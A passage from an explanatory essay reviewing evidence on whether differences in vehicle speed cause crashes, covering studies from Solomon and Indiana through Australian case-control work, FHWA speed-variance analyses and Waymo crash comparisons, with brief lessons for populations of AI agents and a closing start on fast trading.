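Research Triangle Institute's *Speed and Accidents Volume II* (1970) describes an attempt to improve on earlier research, using crashes on the state roads of Monroe County, Indiana. For the first eight months, trained investigators were on call day and night to visit crashes. Sensors in the surface of Highway 37 recorded the speed of passing vehicles. The study covered 200 crashes involving 353 vehicles, and 114 of those crashes, involving 216 vehicles, were on Highway 37.

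In 88 of the 200 crashes (44%), at least one vehicle was turning or reacting to a turning vehicle. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million vehicle-miles, with and without those 88 crashes.

| Speed relative to the average | All roads, all crashes | All roads, no turning crashes | Highway 37, no turning crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15.5 mph below | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
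| 5.5 to 15.5 mph below | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Within 5.5 mph | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph above | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| More than 15.5 mph above | 11.8 | 9.8 | 6.9 |

Leaving out turning crashes cuts the crash rate for the slowest vehicles by more than four-fifths, far more than one would expect from Solomon's guess. The rate for the fastest vehicles falls by only about a sixth. The crash rate varies little within about 15 mph of the average speed. Beyond that range, the rate on Highway 37 is about six times the road's average rate, or eight times the rate for vehicles close to the average speed. For all the roads combined, it is about 12 times the rate for vehicles close to the average speed.

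Research Triangle Institute concluded that the U-shaped curve was real, though much shallower than Solomon's. But each end of the curve is based on only 24 vehicles, and for Highway 37 the ends are based on 12 and 13. According to Davis and colleagues, the sensors identified a crashed vehicle's speed in only nine of 36 attempts, so most of the speeds were still estimates.

The institute knew that errors in these estimates would raise both ends of the curve, and used only five speed bands to limit the effect. Traffic speeds in the county had a standard deviation of about 8 mph, as in the example above, so random errors of 8 to 10 mph would produce a four- to six-fold excess on their own. That is a large part of the excess that remained on Highway 37, though nobody can now establish how large the errors were.

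Even if the remaining U-shaped curve is entirely real, few drivers travel at the speeds where it shows high risk. The Research Triangle Institute assumed that about 2.6% of travel on Highway 37 was more than 15.5 mph below the average speed and another 2.6% was more than 15.5 mph above it. It calculated that bringing all the very slow drivers closer to the average could prevent at most 12% of crash involvements, excluding turning crashes. Doing the same for the very fast drivers could prevent at most 14%.

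Leaving out turning crashes makes sense because they are poor evidence that differences between drivers are dangerous. Every driver has to turn sometimes, so a population of identical drivers would have such crashes too. A car that slows to turn is still much slower than the car behind it, and the institute considered these crashes important. It recommended better junctions and separate lanes for turning left.

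### Slow drivers and slow driving

Some researchers measured how fast people normally drove and then looked at their crash histories, which avoided having to estimate a crashed car's speed. The Federal Highway Administration describes a British study by Munden (1967), who compared each driver's speed with that of the four vehicles ahead and the four behind. Among drivers whom Munden observed more than once, those whose speeds were more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average had significantly higher crash rates, whether they were fast or slow. Drivers observed only once showed no such pattern.

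One observation of a driver's speed is a poor measure of how fast they usually drive, so an analysis based on single observations could easily miss a real effect. Munden's result for drivers observed repeatedly is therefore some evidence for the U-shaped curve. But it concerns people who habitually drive slowly, and they may crash for reasons other than their speed.

Shinar notes in *Speed and Crashes* that a slow driver on an open freeway may be an elderly person with failing cognition, while a slow driver on a crowded city street may be capable and stuck in traffic. The Federal Highway Administration cites a study of night-time police stops in which 48% of drivers going more than 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those going at least 10 mph over it. If drunk drivers slow down to compensate, slow drivers will crash more often even though driving slowly makes each of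 them safer.

In Australia, Fildes and colleagues (1991) measured drivers' speeds without their knowledge, then stopped them and asked about past crashes. On both rural and urban roads, faster drivers reported more crashes, but slow drivers did not. The researchers also saw no vehicles travelling at the very low speeds in Solomon's data, which suggests that Solomon's slowest group was mostly vehicles that were turning, stopping or joining the road.

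*The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019), a review for the European Transport Safety Council, discusses two British studies that used the same method. It points out that a driver's past crashes could have happened anywhere, so they have no direct connection to the speed measured on one road on one day. Slow drivers might also spend more of their time on dangerous roads. Fildes's result is therefore weak evidence against the U, and Munden's result in favour of it is weak for much the same reason.

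### Comparing crashed cars with others at the same spot

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Adelaide began using a stronger design. As Davis and colleagues describe it, the 1997 study by Kloeden and colleagues examined 151 cars in serious crashes on city roads with a limit of 60 km/h (about 37 mph). The researchers worked out each car's speed from physical evidence, such as skid marks and damage. For each crashed car, they used laser speed guns to measure the speeds of four other cars at the same place under similar conditions. They left out cars that were slowing to turn.

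Risk was lowest near or below the median speed and rose steeply above it. Almost 25% of the crashed cars had been going faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of the traffic. The estimates covered speeds as low as 35 km/h, about 15 mph below the limit, and showed no increase in risk for slow cars.

Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001), in *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement on rural roads*, found that drivers below the average speed had a lower risk of a casualty crash, meaning one in which somebody is hurt. The rural study compared 83 crashed cars with 830 others, according to Kloeden and McLean (2001), in *Rural speed and crash risk*. If d is a car's speed minus the average for the traffic, in km/h, its risk relative to a car at the average is

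RR = exp(0.07039d + 0.0008617d²)

The formula applies from 10 km/h below the average speed to 30 km/h above it. Compared with a driver at the average speed, the risk is about 0.54 times as high at 10 km/h below, 2.2 times at 10 km/h above, 5.8 times at 20 above and 18 times at 30 above. In the city, an extra 5 km/h was enough to double the risk. A blood alcohol level of 0.05 g per 100 ml increases the risk by about the same amount, according to Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001), in *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement*.

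This rise is much steeper than the one in Indiana. A rural driver 10 mph above the average has almost four times the average driver's risk on Kloeden's formula, but only about one and a half times on the Indiana figures. Better estimates of speed may explain part of the difference. Another part arises because Kloeden and colleagues counted only crashes that hurt someone. The Australian curve therefore combines the chance of crashing with the chance that a crash causes injury, which increases with speed. In Solomon's data, 100 crashed vehicles produced 31 injuries at 40 mph and 70 at 65 mph.

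ETSC estimates that crash risk rises by about 16% for each km/h above the average speed in urban areas and 11% in rural areas, but warns that these figures are imprecise because few of the crashed cars fell into each speed band.

*Influence of Travelling Speed on the Risk of Injury Accident* (Brenac, Perrin and colleagues, 2015), a French study, supports the general result. It compared 52 crashed cars with 817 others and found that an extra 10 km/h multiplied the risk by about 1.7. With so few crashes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.3. Allowing the curve to bend did not significantly improve the fit, so there was no sign of a U-shaped curve. Risk rose with speed even though Brenac and colleagues kept drunk drivers in. Kloeden and colleagues had excluded drunk drivers from the crashed group but could not exclude them from the comparison group.

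But these studies provide little evidence about very slow drivers. The rural formula stops at 10 km/h (about 6 mph) below the average, well before the speeds at which the Indiana study found an excess. Even the city estimates only just reach those speeds. Brenac and colleagues also note that their study and Kloeden's excluded cars that were overtaking or not in free-flowing traffic. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes many of the crashes that Hauer's theory is about. If a frustrated driver pulls out from behind a slow car and hits an oncoming car, the overtaking car is excluded, and the slow car may not have been in the crash at all.

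Davis and colleagues looked separately at cars that ran off the road, using ten crashes from Adelaide and ten from Minnesota. Risk rose with speed in both samples, and neither supported a U-shaped curve. These results are useful evidence about speed but a weak test of Hauer's theory, because overtaking has little to do with most such crashes.

### How much can overtaking explain?

Overtaking has limited importance, given the types of crash that happen. The Federal Highway Administration cites an analysis of American crashes in 1996 in which fewer than a third of all crashes, and 5% of fatal ones, involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction. Many of these same-direction crashes probably happened because a vehicle slowed for a good reason and the one behind was following too closely or going too fast. On rural roads, the most common crash by far was a single vehicle running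 off the road.

Overtaking could account for more than these shares, because a driver who overtakes badly can also hit an oncoming vehicle or end up in a ditch. It may have mattered more on the roads Solomon studied, where nearly half of the vehicles in crashes were in rear-end collisions or same-direction sideswipes. Still, a theory based on vehicles passing one another can't explain most road deaths.

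The evidence therefore supports the right side of the U, and the best studies find an even steeper rise in risk there, but it does not support most of the left side. Drivers a little below the average speed show no excess risk once turning vehicles are excluded, and in the rural Australian data they are safer than average. Drivers more than about 15 mph below the average may still be in extra danger, as Hauer's theory predicts, but the evidence for this comes from a handful of vehicles whose speeds were uncertain. It would be premature to conclude from the U that a cautious self-driving car is as dangerous as a speeding one.

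The Australian and French studies can't show directly whether fast drivers crash because of their speed or because they are faster than everyone else, because the studies compared cars at the same place and time, where a faster driver is also further above the average. But if the difference from the average were the main danger, slow drivers should also crash more often. In these studies they don't, so speed itself is the better explanation.

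Because the risk curve bends upwards, a wider spread of speeds could cause more crashes even if drivers never interfered with one another. If half the drivers on a rural road went 10 km/h below the average and half went 10 km/h above it, their average risk under Kloeden's formula would be 1.37 times what it would be if everyone drove at the average. That is about the same increase as if everyone drove 4 km/h faster.

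## Do roads with a wider spread of speeds have more crashes because of it?

The slogan "variance kills" rests on comparisons of whole roads, many of which find more crashes where speeds vary more. Drivers at different speeds may be getting in one another's way, or something else, such as a busy junction, may both widen the spread and cause crashes. The pattern can also arise purely from averaging over drivers. Studies of individual cars find little sign that drivers slightly slower than the traffic are in extra danger, which counts against the idea that departing from the average speed is dangerous in itself.

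### Where the slogan comes from

*Speeding, coordination, and the 55 m.p.h. limit* (Lave, 1985) compared death rates on the roads of different American states in 1981 and 1982, taking one type of road at a time. It measured spread as the gap between the average speed and the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed. Lave concluded that "Variance kills, not speed" because, in a regression with the other factors held fixed, the death rate had a strong relationship with spread but no detectable one with average speed.

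In 1989, Garber and Gadiraju similarly found that higher speeds do not necessarily lead to more crashes but a wider spread of speeds does, according to *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes* (Kockelman and Ma, 2007).

Several economists, including Snyder (1989) in *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55-MPH Limit*, challenged Lave's article in the journal that had published it, and Lave (1989) replied under the same title. They disagreed largely about whether average speed also matters after accounting for the spread of speeds. Comparisons of whole roads are poorly suited to settling this question.

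### Why fast roads can look safe

National Academies' *Managing Speed* points out that roads differ in size, quality and location as well as in the speed of their traffic, and that their users differ too. Garber and Gadiraju found that drivers go faster on better-designed roads whatever the posted limit. Better design also prevents crashes, so a fast road may have few crashes despite its speed.

*Investigating the Relationship between Speed Variability Measures and Road Safety* (Hamad and Sacchi, 2021) describes a British study in which Taylor and colleagues first found fewer crashes on roads with higher average speeds. They suspected that road quality was responsible, so they sorted the roads into groups of similar quality and repeated the analysis. This time, higher average speeds went with more crashes. If a regression finds that average speed has no effect, the harm from speed and the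 benefit of good design may have cancelled out.

The same problem affects the spread of speeds. Kockelman and Ma estimated what widens the spread within a lane on Californian freeways. An obstruction added about 6 mph to the standard deviation, and darkness on a stretch with street lights added about 4 mph. The right-hand lane, where vehicles join and leave, had a standard deviation 2.7 mph higher than the lanes on the far left. Obstructions, darkness and merging traffic can all cause crashes directly, so a road with more of them would have both a wider spread and more crashes, even if the spread itself caused no crashes.

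Another weakness of Lave's measure of spread, the gap between the average speed and the 85th percentile, is that it describes only the fast end of the traffic. The gap is large in a state where the fastest drivers go much faster than everyone else, and people who think speed itself causes deaths would also expect more deaths there.

### How averaging produces the pattern by itself

Even a perfect comparison, between roads that are identical in every other way, would not show that differences between drivers cause crashes.

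A wider spread of speeds adds crashes whenever risk rises more and more steeply with speed, as it does in Kloeden's rural curve, even if drivers never affect one another. Suppose that risk is 1 at 80 km/h and doubles with every extra 10 km/h. The average risk is 1 on a road where everyone drives at 80, and (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 on a road where half the drivers go at 70 and half at 90.

More generally, let a driver at speed v have a risk of a·exp(bv), where a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how steeply it rises. If speeds on the road follow a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s, the crash rate for the whole road is

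R = a·exp(bm + b²s²/2)

The extra term, b²s²/2, is the effect of spread. If risk doubles with each additional 10 km/h, b is about 0.069. Widening the standard deviation of speeds from 5 to 10 km/h then adds about 20% to the crash rate, as much as if everyone drove 2.6 km/h faster. On the steeper curve that Kloeden and colleagues estimated for rural Australia, the same widening would add about 36%, assuming the curve also holds for cars slower than those they studied.

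The formula squares b, so its sign doesn't affect the extra term. A wider spread would go with more crashes even if risk fell as speed rose. The correlation therefore can't show whether fast drivers, slow drivers or both are at higher risk.

Davis, who also worked on the study of cars running off the road, made this argument against "variance kills" in 2002. Inferring how individuals behave from a correlation between group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Kockelman and Ma write that Davis clearly demonstrated that a relationship found in aggregate data need not hold in individual data.

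The argument does not prove that spread is harmless. Suppose that other drivers' differences do endanger everyone, so that each driver's risk is a·exp(bv + cs²), where c is the strength of this effect. The road's crash rate becomes

R = a·exp(bm + (b²/2 + c)s²)

A regression on whole roads can estimate only the sum b²/2 + c. To find c, researchers also need b, which has to come from studies of individual drivers. In the example where risk doubles every 10 km/h, b²/2 is 0.0024. A regression should then give 0.0024 for the effect of s² even if drivers never affected one another, so only a larger figure would be evidence of interaction.

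The distinction matters for policy. On the road where half the drivers go at 70 and half at 90, getting everyone to drive at either 90 or 70 would eliminate the spread. If each driver's risk depends only on their own speed, moving everyone to 90 would raise the average risk from 1.25 to 2, while moving everyone to 70 would cut it to 0.5. Anyone who takes "variance kills" literally would consider these two policies equally good.

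### Recent studies with more data

The Federal Highway Administration has since repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Its *Development of Speed Crash Modification Factors (CMFs) Using SHRP2 Roadway Information Database* (2024) covers 11,400 stretches of road in Washington and North Carolina, which had about 46,000 crashes in 2017 and 2018. Engineers multiply a road's predicted number of crashes by a crash modification factor to account for one of the road's features.

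The researchers predicted the number of crashes on each stretch of road from its traffic and design, as if speed had no effect. They then sorted the stretches by the standard deviation of speed and compared the predicted number of crashes with the actual number. The table gives the results for rural freeways in Washington.

| Standard deviation of speed (mph) | Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | Recorded ÷ predicted |
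|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6–3.2 | 393 | 449 | 0.88 |
| 3.2–3.5 | 368 | 438 | 0.84 |
| 3.5–3.9 | 373 | 398 | 0.94 |
| 3.9–4.5 | 448 | 461 | 0.97 |
| 4.5–6.0 | 682 | 491 | 1.39 |
| 6.0–15.5 | 770 | 425 | 1.81 |

The stretches with the most variable speeds had about twice as many crashes, relative to the prediction, as those with the least variable speeds. Most of the increase comes above a standard deviation of 4.5 mph. The fitted curves imply that doubling the standard deviation goes with about 50% more crashes on rural freeways in both states.

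Measures of speed variation were the best predictors of every type of crash on rural freeways. On urban and suburban main roads, the best predictor was more often the gap between the average speed and the speed limit. The factor for all rural freeway crashes improved accuracy modestly, reducing the average prediction error by 7.7% in Washington and 9.8% in North Carolina on stretches set aside for testing.

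These results are not an independent test of Lave's claim that spread matters more than average speed, though they look like strong support for it. The researchers dropped average speed from the final comparison, partly because of earlier findings, including Lave's. Average speed had done worse than spread in their early results for Washington's rural freeways, but those results don't separate the effects of speed and road design either.

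A more serious problem is that the measure does not seem to describe differences between drivers. The speed data give average travel times for five-minute periods, and FHWA defines the measure as the standard deviation of average operating speed, so it describes variation over time. Suppose all traffic on a freeway moves at 65 mph in nine periods out of ten and at 35 mph in the tenth, because of a queue or a snowstorm. The standard deviation is 9 mph, which would put the road in the table's most dangerous group, even though all drivers are going the same speed at any given time.

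If differences between drivers' speeds caused the crashes, spread should mainly predict crashes between vehicles, so single-vehicle crashes offer a partial check. In Washington, the fitted curve matched single-vehicle crashes that caused only property damage even more closely than crashes between vehicles. Bad weather or poor road surfaces would explain that more easily than overtaking would. In North Carolina, spread was closely related to crashes between vehicles and hardly related to single-vehicle crashes that hurt someone, which fits the speed-difference explanation better.

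Watkins, Hunter and colleagues studied main roads in Georgia using speeds from phones and navigation devices (*Safety Performance Metrics for Decision Making*, 2021). Differences between speed percentiles, such as the gap between the 85th percentile and the median, were more informative about crashes than any single percentile. Models that used only the 85th percentile gave counterintuitive results that depended on which other variables were included.

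Watkins and colleagues recommend using these differences to find places that may need safety work, which is sensible whatever the cause. A wide spread of speeds can help engineers locate a dangerous junction even if the junction itself causes the crashes. But making everyone drive at the same speed would not necessarily fix the junction.

### Speeds in the minutes before a crash

If a sudden increase in the spread of speeds triggers crashes, it should be visible shortly before they happen. Kockelman and Ma looked for such increases on six freeways in Orange County, California. Of the 744 crashes in their database from January 1998, they analysed the 55 that injured or killed someone.

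Sensors in each lane counted passing vehicles every 30 seconds and recorded the share of time a vehicle was above them. Kockelman and Ma used the readings from the half hour before each crash, but excluded the final two and a half minutes because reported crash times are imprecise. That left about 2,900 readings for whole sections of road.

Neither the average speed nor the spread of speeds rose or fell as a crash approached. The researchers also tried to predict from each reading whether a crash would follow within three, five or ten minutes, but their models did little better than one that ignored traffic conditions.

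The measurements were too crude to rule out an effect. Reported crash times may have been wrong by five minutes or more, and a dangerous difference in speed can come and go within 30 seconds. The sensors did not measure speed, so the researchers calculated it from estimates of vehicle length. They then inferred the spread of speeds within each lane from how much the average speed varied over five consecutive readings.

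The design has another limitation that better sensors would not fix. Every reading comes from a half hour that ended in a crash. If speeds had been unusually varied for the whole half hour, its beginning and end would look the same, and the study would find no difference. The result is modest evidence that a sudden change in spread doesn't trigger crashes, but very weak evidence about whether roads are more dangerous when speeds vary widely for hours at a time.

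Other studies of freeway traffic have conflicting results. Hamad and Sacchi cite research by Lee and colleagues on a 10-kilometre stretch of a Toronto expressway, where more variable speeds, both within and across lanes, were associated with higher crash rates. But Golob and colleagues, whose data Kockelman and Ma used, divided traffic in Orange County into eight types. In the morning peak, the crash rate was highest in heavy congestion, at 6.3 crashes per million vehicle-miles, and lowest in fast traffic close to the road's capacity, at 0.6. Speeds varied little in both, so spread can't explain the tenfold difference between them.

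A wider spread of speeds could still plausibly cause some crashes by giving vehicles more chances to come into conflict. Hamad and Sacchi describe a theoretical comparison by Elvik and colleagues, who counted 32 points of potential conflict when all the vehicles travelled at the same speed and 42 when the same number of vehicles travelled at different speeds. That is about 30% more opportunities for a crash, although most of the conflicts were there without any spread. The calculation does not show how many of the extra conflicts would end in a crash.

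### Lower speed limits for trucks

The best test would be to change the spread of speeds on some roads and see what happened to crashes. Some American states came close to doing this after Congress allowed states, in 1987, to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. They raised it only for cars, leaving trucks at 55, while other states raised it for all vehicles.

FHWA's *The Safety Impacts of Differential Speed Limits on Rural Interstate Highways* (2004) summarises a study of nine states during the 1990s, three of which switched policy:

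| State and year | Limits before | Limits after | Expected change in average speed | Expected change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1994 | Cars 65, trucks 55 | 65 for all | Up | Down |
| Arkansas, 1996 | 65 for all | Cars 70, trucks 65 | Up | Up |
| Idaho, 1998 | 75 for all | Cars 75, trucks 65 | Down | Up |

The researchers compared the number of crashes in each state with an estimate of how many it would have had without the change. Of the three states that changed policy, Arkansas had the lowest ratio of actual to expected crashes, followed by Virginia and then Idaho. Arkansas should have done worst if either speed or spread were decisive, because its new limits should have increased both. Among states that kept the same policy, Washington had different limits for cars and trucks and had about as many crashes as expected. Arizona and North Carolina had a single limit and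 had more crashes than expected, although North Carolina also raised its limit.

The study found no consistent effect on safety, but this is weak evidence that spread is harmless, because the limits may barely have changed the spread. FHWA reports that the policies generally did not affect speeds, and the researchers had no separate speed data for cars and trucks. In an earlier study of 11 states, Freedman and Williams found that trucks with a 55 mph limit went about as fast as trucks in states where the limit was 65 for everyone.

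The full FHWA report, *Safety Effects of Differential Speed Limits* (2005), also found that the relationship between traffic volume and crashes differed from site to site within a state. It suggests that future researchers study a few states for several years and collect data on crashes and the spread of speeds for each stretch of road.

A later study of Idaho suggests the opposite of the state's earlier result. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install 10 mph differential speed limit on rural Interstate Highways* gives its estimate, based on data from 1992 to 2011. With a limit of 75 mph for cars and 65 mph for trucks, the state had an estimated 0.914 times as many crashes as it would otherwise have had, a reduction of about 9%. The standard error is 0.051, so the 95% confidence interval, about 0.81 to 1.01, just includes no effect.

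Even a definite reduction in crashes would not show that spread is safe, because a lower limit for trucks also lowers the average speed. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles on a highway are trucks, speeds have a standard deviation of 5 mph, and every truck slows down by 10 mph. The average falls by 2 mph and the standard deviation rises to 6.4 mph. If risk doubles every 10 km/h (about 6 mph) for cars and trucks alike, the trucks' lower speed alone cuts the average risk by about 13%. Conflicts between cars and trucks would have to increase this reduced risk by more than 15% to cancel out the benefit. A small overall reduction could therefore combine a real increase in risk from spread with a slightly larger decrease from lower speed.

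These studies show that a wide spread of speeds is often a useful sign of a dangerous road, but not that it causes many of the crashes. Spread probably has some effect through overtaking and merging, but nobody has cleanly separated it from the effects of fast driving, road design and congestion.

### What carries over to AI agents

The averaging problem applies to any population, including AI agents. Suppose a company runs several online marketplaces and finds more failed orders where agents' response times vary most. If very fast agents fail much more often than moderately fast ones, this pattern could appear even if no agent disrupted another. The company would need to check whether the same agent fails more often when the response times of the agents around it vary more.

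As on roads, variety and failures can rise together because of some other cause. For example, a marketplace with complicated products might attract many kinds of agent and also produce many failed orders. The company would also need to separate differences between agents from changes over time, since a single model may respond quickly at night and slowly when its servers are busy.

A rule that applies to only some agents, like a speed limit for trucks, can change the average and the spread at the same time, which makes its effects hard to interpret. If a marketplace required human approval for purchases by one developer's agents, agents would be more cautious on average, but caution would also vary more among them. To learn anything from the change in failed orders, the marketplace would have to measure both changes and confirm that people were reading the requests and not approving them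 automatically.

AI researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times and change only the agents it meets. Road researchers can't keep sending the same driver down the same road with different traffic, so they have to rely heavily on comparisons between places.

The size of the effects on roads does not carry over to AI agents. Crash risk rises steeply with speed partly because, as Hamad and Sacchi note, a faster car travels further before it stops and its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. No comparable law links an AI agent's speed or caution to the harm it does. Harm might rise steeply, level off or even fall as agents get faster, so we can't tell from the road studies even whether a wider spread of speeds would add to the harm.

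Speed is also an unusually simple trait, because any two vehicles can be compared by how fast they are going. Agents' conventions cannot be ranked or averaged in this way, so there is no central value to move outliers towards.

Finally, drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, whereas the errors of AI agents built on one model are often correlated. Studies of speed variation can't measure the danger from correlated errors, because a fleet of identical agents would have no spread.

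## What happens when fast or cautious machines share a road or a market with others?

Driverless taxis and trading programs have worked alongside people and other machines for years. The taxis keep to speed limits that many drivers around them ignore, and some trading programs react far faster than their rivals. If differences in caution or speed are dangerous in themselves, human drivers should crash into cautious cars more often than into one another, and slow traders should lose money to fast ones.

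### Why so many driverless-car crashes are rear-end crashes

The worry about cautious cars goes back to the first crash reports. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers reports from companies testing self-driving cars between 2014 and 2017. The most common crash was a conventional vehicle hitting the back of a test car, which happened twice as often as rear-end crashes do among conventional cars. But California required these companies to report any damage, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that hurt someone.

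Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. To try to make the comparison fair, they read Waymo's account of each of its crashes and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table gives crashes per million miles.

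| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo ÷ human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hits another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
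| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |

Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of the 64 crashes (20%), compared with 11% of crashes for human drivers. Waymo's share was nearly double even though its rate of such crashes was 40% lower, because its total crash rate was 68% lower. If Waymo had matched human drivers on every other type of crash, its share would have been about 7%.

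More recent data show the same pattern. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its crashes with a reported injury, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers over the same distance. But Waymo had only 88 of these front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell much further, from an expected 404 to 15. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, also found that intersection crashes fell the most.

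The 88 crashes include both those in which the Waymo hit somebody and those in which somebody hit the Waymo. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role, so human drivers would have had about 85 of each. If Waymo's cars hit others 91% less often, as Teoh and colleagues found, then somebody else hit the Waymo in about 80 of the 88 crashes, only slightly fewer than the expected 85. The same calculation for crashes that set off an airbag gives about 31, against an expected 29. These estimates are rough, since the 91% is based on only two crashes, but they suggest that the 40% reduction in the table may be too large.

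Human drivers therefore probably run into Waymo's cars about as often as they run into one another, or somewhat less often. If mismatched caution were a serious danger, these crashes should be much more common. Rear-end crashes make up a high share of Waymo's crashes mostly because its cars avoid the other types.

### Could caution still cause some of these crashes?

A rate that looks normal can still miss some harm. Waymo's cars might brake in ways that surprise people but spend more time on slow roads, where rear-end crashes are less serious. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not the time of day. Injury counts also tend to be lower for cars that are often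 empty, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the table had nobody inside.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of abrupt braking in federal crash reports from all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit automated cars about eight times as often as automated cars hit them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one. If automated cars brake abruptly, part of that difference comes from extra crashes they provoke. Jang found that automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars in the same position, and concluded that the data showed no sign of abrupt braking.

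But this is a weak test, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the car behind reaches it. A better test would compare how sharply each car slowed in the seconds before impact.

Caution is easier to see in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Jang found that the automated car was stationary at impact in 65% of these crashes, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The automated car may have stopped to soften a collision it could not avoid, or stopped where other drivers did not expect it to. Waymo's cars have 77% fewer sideswipes per mile than human drivers, so stopping has not made such crashes common.

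*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, however, found that automated vehicles were slowing down before a crash more often than human-driven ones. Nearly half of its 2,100 automated vehicles had only driver assistance, with a person still responsible for driving, so its results are weak evidence about driverless cars in particular.

A larger gap is that all these comparisons attribute crashes only to the vehicles involved in them. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car, so if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count against Waymo. Studies of slow human drivers also leave out crashes like this, which are the kind of harm a cautious vehicle might cause.

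Waymo's record also doesn't represent driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates, including minor crashes, for fleets that shared San Francisco's streets with the same human drivers. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it opened to paying customers.

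Front-to-rear crashes made up 17% of Cruise's more serious crashes and 30% of Waymo's, according to Teoh and colleagues. But if Cruise crashed about four times as often per mile, its rate of front-to-rear crashes was still more than twice Waymo's, so the smaller share doesn't show that Cruise had less trouble with the drivers behind it. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and Waymo is the only operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers can't calculate a crash rate without mileage. They could calculate one for Cruise in San Francisco because it had reported its mileage there to a California regulator.

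### What happens as driverless cars become more common?

So far, driverless cars have mostly encountered human drivers. As their share of traffic grows, they will encounter one another more often. A simple model can show whether mixed traffic is dangerous during this transition.

Let p be the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and suppose that cars follow one another at random. Rear-end crashes per million miles of all traffic are then

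C(p) = h(1 − p)² + (s + t)p(1 − p) + ap²

Human drivers hit other human drivers at rate h and driverless cars at rate s. Driverless cars hit human drivers at rate t and one another at rate a. The table above gives h = 0.43, s = 0.26 and t = 0.04. There is no good estimate of a, but 0.04 is a reasonable guess.

On these figures, rear-end crashes fall by about 13% when a tenth of traffic is driverless and by about 55% when half is. The first driverless cars on a road would increase the total number of rear-end crashes only if s + t were more than 2h, which is 0.86. The sum is 0.30, and would be about 0.61 even at the top of both statistical ranges.

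That result combines the effect of better drivers with the effect of mixing two kinds of driver. To separate them, compare the mixed road with two separate roads, one all human and one all driverless, that carry the same traffic. The difference is

p(1 − p)(s + t − h − a)

so mixing adds crashes only if s + t is greater than h + a. With the figures above it is smaller, 0.30 against 0.47, and mixing slightly reduces crashes. If human drivers really hit driverless cars as often as they hit one another, s is 0.43 and the two sides are equal. Either way, the mixture does no visible harm, and the benefit comes mainly from cars that rarely hit anything in front of them. But the true value of s + t could be as high as 0.61, so some harm from mixing remains possible.

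The model can't capture lane changes, queues or human drivers who adapt to driverless cars. Computer simulations can include these, but only by assuming how each kind of driver behaves. *Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019) counted conflicts, moments when two simulated vehicles would have collided if neither had changed course. Conflicts fell by 12–47% when a quarter of vehicles were automated, by 50–80% at half, by 82–92% at three-quarters and by 90–94% when all were.

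If each automated car removed only its own share of conflicts, the reduction would be about 23% with a quarter of cars automated and 46% with half. Mixed traffic in the simulation mostly did better than that, though it sometimes did worse when few cars were automated. The automated cars communicated with one another and followed rules the researchers had written for them, so the results show what well-coordinated cars could achieve, not what cars from competing companies will achieve.

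A uniform fleet also doesn't guarantee that a is zero. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor crashes in 2023 in which one driverless Cruise car sideswiped another.

### How a fast trader beats a slow one

A trader on a stock exchange can profit from another trader's delay, but a faster or more cautious car does not gain from the mistakes of the cars around it.

Exchanges depend on market makers, firms that post offers to buy and sell and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. The price of a closely related investment then jumps on another exchange, and everyone watching can tell that the shares are now worth £10.02. The offer is now stale, meaning its price no longer reflects what everybody knows.

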